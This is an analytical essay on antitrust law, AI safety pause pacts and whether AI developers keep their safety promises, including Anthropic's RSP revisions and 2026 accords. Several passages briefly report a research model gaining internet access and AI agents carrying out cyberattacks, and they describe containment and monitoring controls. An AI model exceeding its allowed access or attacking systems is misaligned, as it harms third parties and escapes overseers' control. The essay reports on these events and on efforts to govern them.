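Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm to it.

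Competition law would probably allow joint testing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects that most testing of one another's models, sharing of incident reports and joint building of test models would be lawful under the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 adds some protection. Under the Act, courts cannot treat qualifying joint research and testing as illegal per se, and developers that notify the authorities can limit any damages to the actual loss.

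Testing unreleased models carries more antitrust risk than testing released ones, because it may show a rival what a developer will release and when. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only released models in a 2025 joint exercise because they feared regulators. A promise to delay a release until the rival has finished testing is riskier still, since it limits output for as long as the tests last.

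A joint pause faces much greater legal risk. The central problem, according to Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, is that rivals who agree to pause are promising each other not to build or sell anything new for a while. If a judge saw this promise as a restriction of output, the developers could not defend it by pointing to the dangers of AI. They might persuade the court to apply the rule of reason, because judges sometimes avoid per se treatment when an arrangement is unfamiliar. But the Supreme Court has already rejected a similar safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

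Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developers. This gives a judge a reason to be lenient, but a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation.

Courts would probably treat cash payments for slowing down most harshly. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), a company that ran bar exam courses left the Georgia market to a competitor in return for fees and a share of revenue, and the Supreme Court held the deal illegal on its face. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), where a drug maker had paid rivals to delay cheaper versions of its product, the Court applied the less strict rule of reason, but those payments settled a patent dispute. A and B have no such dispute, so *Palmer* seems the closer precedent. They could avoid payments by taking turns delaying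 their releases, A this year and B next year, but that would still be an agreement about output.

Commitment, notification, verification and penalties all help a pause last, but as Felstead points out, they also help prove that an agreement exists. An IDP would add a dated record of who paid whom to hold back. Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so a developer that broke the agreement might get its deposit back, and the deposit would no longer deter it.

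The risk of a lawsuit also affects whether the pact is time-consistent. Suppose the pact costs customers 2 in period 3 through higher prices and later models. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their loss, or 6. If they have a one-in-three chance of winning, continuing the pact in that period costs A and B an expected 2, which is all the surplus they have left.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

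*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a pause that starts only when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The model's developer stops work on it and on similar models. The other developers learn of the result and stop work on similar models too, and all resume once they meet a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this scheme, and Felstead later assessed their legal risk.

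| Version | What holds developers to it | Who checks | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | In between |
| Required pausing | The law | A regulator | None |

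The penalties in a pausing agreement work like the deposit in the running example. Alaga and Schuett note that a developer could decide to pay the fine and carry on. If A gains 3 from a secret breach and the fine is 2, A will breach and pay the fine unless it fears for its reputation.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that in a variant where each developer hires its own auditor, a developer that is behind may even want to trigger a pause to catch up. They also expect developers to disagree about when to resume, because the others will want to restart before the one whose model failed. A joint vote on when to resume might itself violate competition law.

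They prefer the mutual auditor to the other private arrangements. Writing as non-experts on antitrust law, they imagined that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the legal problem. Felstead is less optimistic, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. An independent auditor and objective tests would at least give the developers an argument for having the agreement judged under the rule of reason.

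A legal requirement to pause solves the competition-law problem most completely, because developers that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also reduce the need for payments, since a regulator could make racing less attractive by fining developers that resumed early.

Felstead thinks a developer that voluntarily pauses alone takes little legal risk but also achieves little. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, however, firms slow down without a contract or payment because it is in each firm's own interest. US courts have declined to treat this kind of parallel conduct as an agreement when companies merely react to one another. In practice, developers would still need to know that their rivals were slowing down, and assuring each other of this may be enough to get them sued.

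### The lawsuit and the request for an exemption

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over an alleged agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' public statements, and cites no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman had replied that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs use both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the risk and went ahead.

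*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to the companies slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Their complaint does not establish what the law is, but it shows that developers can face a claim for triple damages without having signed anything.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public what new ones should cover. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed protecting joint research by companies with a combined market share of up to 25 percent, but the leading AI developers together would probably exceed that. New guidelines would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

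Developers have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law that would let them slow down together, and the Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As of early December 2026, it appears that no exemption has become law and the agencies have not issued new guidelines.

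Narrower changes are possible. A May 2025 draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would exempt exchanges of information or assistance that reduce the risks of frontier models. The bill would protect joint testing but might not cover a pause, which is not information and not obviously assistance. Felstead would amend the 1993 act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, under a transparent, time-limited process that is open to review. However, a fixed time limit would give the pact a last period, in which developers would be tempted to break it.

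Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it would respond to a particular plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This seems right for testing. For a pause, a favorable letter would remove the Justice Department as a possible opponent, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

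EU law raises similar difficulties. A 2023 regulation, quoted by Felstead, favors joint research partly because of the expected benefits to consumers from new products and their "quicker launch". Developers could use that reasoning to defend joint testing, but hardly to defend a pause that delays new products.

### Protecting incumbents

A lawful pact might be worse than an unlawful one if its members used it to keep competitors out. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He worried that the regulations would keep new companies out while the exemption let existing ones coordinate. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026),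 in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says about the danger, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. For instance, a rule that every developer must admit outside evaluators would require Anthropic's competitors to adopt a practice that Anthropic has already adopted.

Amodei had addressed this kind of worry in August, before these criticisms appeared. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted at the time and The Code archived, he wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones. He cited California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that Anthropic supported and that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He added that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would hold back the very best models without restricting companies that are catching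 up.

The example with a third developer shows why this promise might be hard to keep. With C outside the pact, A and B could earn 23 together over three periods by holding back, compared with 30 if C did not exist. A licensing rule that shut C out would be worth 7 to them. It would also raise the pact's surplus at period 2 from −1 to 4, so suitable payments could hold the pact together. A and B would have a reason to lobby for the rule even if they had signed the pact purely out of concern for safety. If the law left C free to catch up, as Amodei says he wants, their pact would again last only one period.

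## What became of earlier promises

A and B stay in their pact or leave it according to payoffs in a table. Nobody has such a table for real developers, but some of them have been making public promises about safety since 2023, and a few of those promises have already become inconvenient. Most were promises to the public or to a government, so no rival gave anything in return. As with a pact, though, the test was whether the developer would still want to keep its word once doing so became burdensome.

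### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) made the best-known of these promises in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into levels by the damage they could do and listed precautions for each level. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it became able to build stronger models before it could take the matching precautions. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy and pointed out that it was acting unilaterally.

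Anthropic could amend the policy through a formal process, and it reserved the right to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. Ordinary competition did not justify loosening them. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

Anthropic softened this position a year later. In the second version, from October 2024, it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, since its own model would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

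On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause and gave three main reasons (Anthropic, 2026). The first was that its tests were ambiguous. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave unclear results. The second reason was that the federal government had done little about AI safety. The third was that one company might be unable to take the strictest precautions alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report according to which nobody can currently protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

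Other statements from the company emphasized competition more. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider. A board member described the new approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", the method Odysseus used to guard against future temptation.

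Anthropic now separates the commitments it will keep regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. It publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", along with a risk report every three to six months. It would still delay development if it were leading the race and the risk of catastrophe were significant, though it decides for itself whether each condition holds. The condition about leading makes some sense, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model only the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down.

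The original promise would probably have been hard to keep, because it required Anthropic to hold back even if its rivals raced ahead. In 2023 it was easy to keep, since no model was close to triggering a pause. By early 2026 the company's revenue was growing so fast that a pause would have been far more expensive than in 2023.

It is less clear whether Anthropic broke its word. The company says it introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost, so at that level it did not have to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. It withdrew the promise before the harder levels came into force. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders nevertheless consider the commitments broken, and that some now regard all such promises as worthless. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* doubted that Anthropic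 had ever been likely to pause until its safety measures were good enough.

The criticism grew in November 2026, when signers of a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that they accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organizers also cited the February decision. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed, and the Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic can reply that it followed its own amendment process, but this gives a rival little reason to rely on such a promise, because a developer that can withdraw a promise alone, just before it becomes burdensome, is hardly bound by it.

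The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three revisions in the 29 months before the February rewrite and four in the four and a half months after it, though some of these may be minor. Frequent revision is not in itself a defect. Petrosian's method for players with limited foresight depends on it, but those players revise their agreement together and at set times.

State law now gives such policies some force. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that policies of this kind became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore holds a developer to its promise only until the developer rewrites it. The maximum fine is $1 million per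 violation, while the secret breach in the running example gains A $3 billion. (Anthropic meets these requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so even the original promise to pause might have fallen outside the law.)

### Seoul, and OpenAI's clause about rivals

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made a similar promise to the British and South Korean governments. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and set thresholds for intolerable risk. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

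The Seoul commitments included no exception for competition, but they let each company choose its own thresholds and judge whether a model had crossed them. Publishing a framework was easy, and most of the leading developers did it. METR later counted twelve companies with published frameworks. The promise not to build a model is more demanding, and Anthropic's February rewrite is hard to reconcile with it. Anthropic now accepts that it may go ahead without the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. It could answer that the commitments left the thresholds to each company.

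In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to allow the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

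Under the same framework, OpenAI has pledged to stop developing any model that reaches its "critical" risk level until it can build better controls, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Several outside experts thought the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident might have crossed that level, but OpenAI did not confirm it. OpenAI has rated two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, critical for cyber risk, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Outsiders cannot tell from the ratings alone whether OpenAI had to pause, because the pledge depends on whether its controls are good enough, which OpenAI also judges.

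### How an exit clause makes a promise easier to keep

Suppose A promises to hold back whatever B does, in the one-period game with a 30 percent chance of disaster. If B holds back, A gets 4 by keeping its promise and 3.5 by racing, so it keeps the promise. If B races, A gets 0.7 by keeping the promise and 2.1 by breaking it, so A races too. Now suppose A adds a clause that frees it whenever B races. A still prefers to hold back if B does, and if B races, A can race without breaking its word. The clause lets A keep its promise whatever B does, but only by reducing what A has promised.

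Without the risk of disaster, the clause is not enough, because A would do better by racing even while B held back. A would then break the weaker promise too, unless it had something to lose later.

A clause that releases a developer from its promise when rivals race may weaken the promise more than it seems to. Suppose there are five developers, and each has a 90 percent chance of holding back in any given year, independently of the others. If one rival's failure to hold back is enough to release developer A, A's promise has a 66 percent chance of binding it for a whole year and a 28 percent chance of binding it for three. If all five have the same clause, one developer's decision to race frees the other four at once, whereas with unconditional promises those four would have to break their word to race.

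OpenAI's conditions prevent safeguards from collapsing completely. Suppose A and B each normally spend 3 on safeguards and C releases a dangerous model after spending only 1. If we treat spending as a measure of protection, A and B can both cut back to slightly more than 1, but no further, so C sets the standard for everyone. Anthropic used the same worry to justify dropping its promise, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An exit clause can have the same effect even if no one pauses.

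Such a clause also gives a developer a reason to judge its rivals harshly. A might decide that B's safeguards are not "comparable" because doing so would save A money. In a pact, an outside judge would have to decide whether they are, just as someone other than B has to decide whether A forfeits its deposit.

### One round of testing in 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused as many as 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

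OpenAI and Anthropic had promised each other one round of access, so they needed no exit clause. WIRED reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that summer, accusing OpenAI staff of violating its terms of service, but would still allow access for safety evaluations. The testing survived a commercial dispute, which is encouraging, but it required little of either company, because neither had to delay a model or show the other anything unreleased.

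In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic drafted an agreement to keep testing, then dropped it. The agreement would have created later dates at which either company might want to leave. Neither has explained why they dropped it, so we can't say whether they foresaw this kind of problem, had legal worries or lost interest.

### From the July letter to the December deadlines

Governments also asked for early access to models in 2026. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing center examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In June, President Trump asked AI companies in general for early access. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that he had cut the voluntary review period from 90 days in an earlier version of the order to 30. A shorter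 review delays a release less, so developers are more likely to cooperate, but it also gives testers less time to find problems.

In the second half of the year, developers turned from testing to slowing down. They took or announced six main steps:

| Step | What binds a developer | What developers only endorsed | Done by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Nothing | An international effort to build tools for pacing | The US has taken steps toward an incident hotline with China |
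| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | Nothing | – | Both pauses are over, and OpenAI has new containment rules |
| Amodei's three-step plan, 12 September | Anthropic's public commitment to admit evaluators | Industry-wide limits and global coordination | Evaluators are at work in Anthropic, and OpenAI has signed narrower agreements |
| White House accord, 29 September | A voluntary promise by six companies | Possible laws later | The companies have set deadlines for December and January |
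| Joint standards body | Nothing yet | Common standards | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are still planning it |
| Amodei's second essay, November | Anthropic's own announcements | Five principles for legislation | Anthropic has announced a 14-day wait and a delay to its next model |

The July letter mattered mostly because of who signed it. Nolan lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers, so it had support from people who could influence training decisions. The signers did not commit their companies to anything. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the developers wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would apply to all of them at once.

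OpenAI paused some work unilaterally. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

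OpenAI did pause both times, and presumably gave something up by doing so, but it had promised no rival that it would stop, and it decided for itself when to resume. Both pauses were short enough that a competitor would have gained little ground. They show that a developer will stop for days or weeks to fix a danger in its own systems, but a pact might require it to stop for much longer because of a danger in another developer's systems.

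The chief executives' endorsements came between the two pauses. Amodei published his first essay on the morning of 12 September. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis approved of the direction but said "the details need working through". That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, people would know they had only wanted regulation that favored them.

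Sacks had a point, since a developer that intends to race loses nothing by praising restraint and may gain if its rivals believe it. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step of his plan, the embedded evaluators. Limits on the rate of progress would have to wait for industry-wide coordination and government support. Starting with evaluators was sensible because admitting them is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and a later promise to slow down is worth little unless somebody can check it.

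Six companies signed a safety accord at the White House on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee makes sure the company fixes whatever they find. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Sacks treated it as an achievement.

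The signers will probably keep most of this promise. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that they had already adopted several of the practices, and a promise to continue an existing practice is time-consistent almost by definition. The promise would be harder to keep if an auditor found that a company's controls were failing just before an important release. The company would then have to fix the problem, but the published commitments do not oblige it to stop training or selling the model while it does so.

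The accord originally had no dates. In October, a White House task force on AI started work with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In early December, the companies and the task force agreed on a timetable. Stan reports that each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a first meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The dates still make the promises easier to judge, since anyone will be able to see in January whether each of the six companies has hired an auditor.

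Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body might eventually do some of the jobs that A and B need an outsider for, such as deciding whether a project counts as a breach or when a pause should end. To hold deposits or order a pause, it would need authority that the companies have not yet said they will grant, and competition law might stop them from granting it.

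Amodei's second essay, in November, came with the most concrete restraint so far, the 14-day wait and the delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next pretraining run. Amodei calls these first steps, and Anthropic hopes to formalize them over time. Until then, it can reverse them as easily as it adopted them. He also writes that if Anthropic ever concluded that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This restores a version of the 2023 promise, but without a published threshold, so nobody outside the company could tell when Anthropic was obliged to stop.

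Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the standard Anthropic is setting "woefully inadequate". But he agrees with Amodei that a federal law should not stop states from going further or weaken companies' liability for harm.

### Why a broken promise is hard to interpret

The oldest of these promises dates from September 2023, and only one developer has clearly withdrawn a burdensome one. Three years and a handful of companies are not enough to estimate how often developers keep their word. Most of the promises have also never been tested, and we have mostly observed developers when their promises were easy to keep.

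Even the clearest case, Anthropic giving up its promise to pause, has several possible explanations, each calling for a different remedy. If Anthropic did so because rivals were racing, a pact with them might have saved the promise. If its own growth had made pausing too expensive, a pact would also have needed payments or a deposit. If the reason was that tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous, A and B would have the same problem and might argue for months about whether the condition for a pause had been met. And if no company could build the required safeguards alone, a pause might never have ended without a government's help. Anthropic's public statements support most of these explanations to some extent, but we can't tell how much each mattered.

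To separate them, we would need to know what the company expected to earn by pausing and by carrying on, and how likely it thought a disaster was. Developers keep those estimates to themselves, and some of the relevant payoffs don't appear in their accounts. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that rivals then often take an interest in the practice. If he is right, a developer that breaks a promise may lose talented people, but outsiders can't tell how many, or whether Anthropic lost any after February.

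A kept promise can also mislead, because the action may have had another cause. OpenAI paused its most capable models eight days after Altman endorsed pacing, which looks as if he was acting on his endorsement. Yet OpenAI attributed the pause to a security failure, and might well have paused even if Amodei had never written his essay. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances that are not obvious to outsiders.

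### What Congress might enforce

Three proposals in Congress would replace some of these promises with legal duties, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer that month, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

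Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards in its revised form, so safety would depend mostly on the power to block a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would make shared safety testing a legal condition for selling a model, so a developer could no longer gain customers by skipping the tests. If the requirement covered only release, though, a developer could still train a stronger model and use it for its own research.

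The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, comes closest to enforcing a pact. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

A limit that starts later would change incentives before it takes effect. Suppose A and B know at the start of period 2 that a law will make both of them hold back in period 3, when each will earn 6 whatever has happened before. Each can expect 5 + 6 = 11 from keeping the pact and 4 + 6 = 10 from racing openly in period 2, so neither would leave, even without payments between them. Without the law, A would leave because it could expect 12 from racing.

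But the law would also protect a cheat from retaliation. A developer that secretly breached the pact in period 2 would earn 9 + 6 = 15, because its rival could not respond by racing in period 3. Deterring this without a deposit would require an 80 percent chance of immediate discovery, compared with 60 percent for A under the original payment schedule. The required chance would be higher if the hidden model still gave the cheat an advantage after the law took effect. A government that wanted to limit the speed of development would therefore do well to send in the evaluators before the limits begin.
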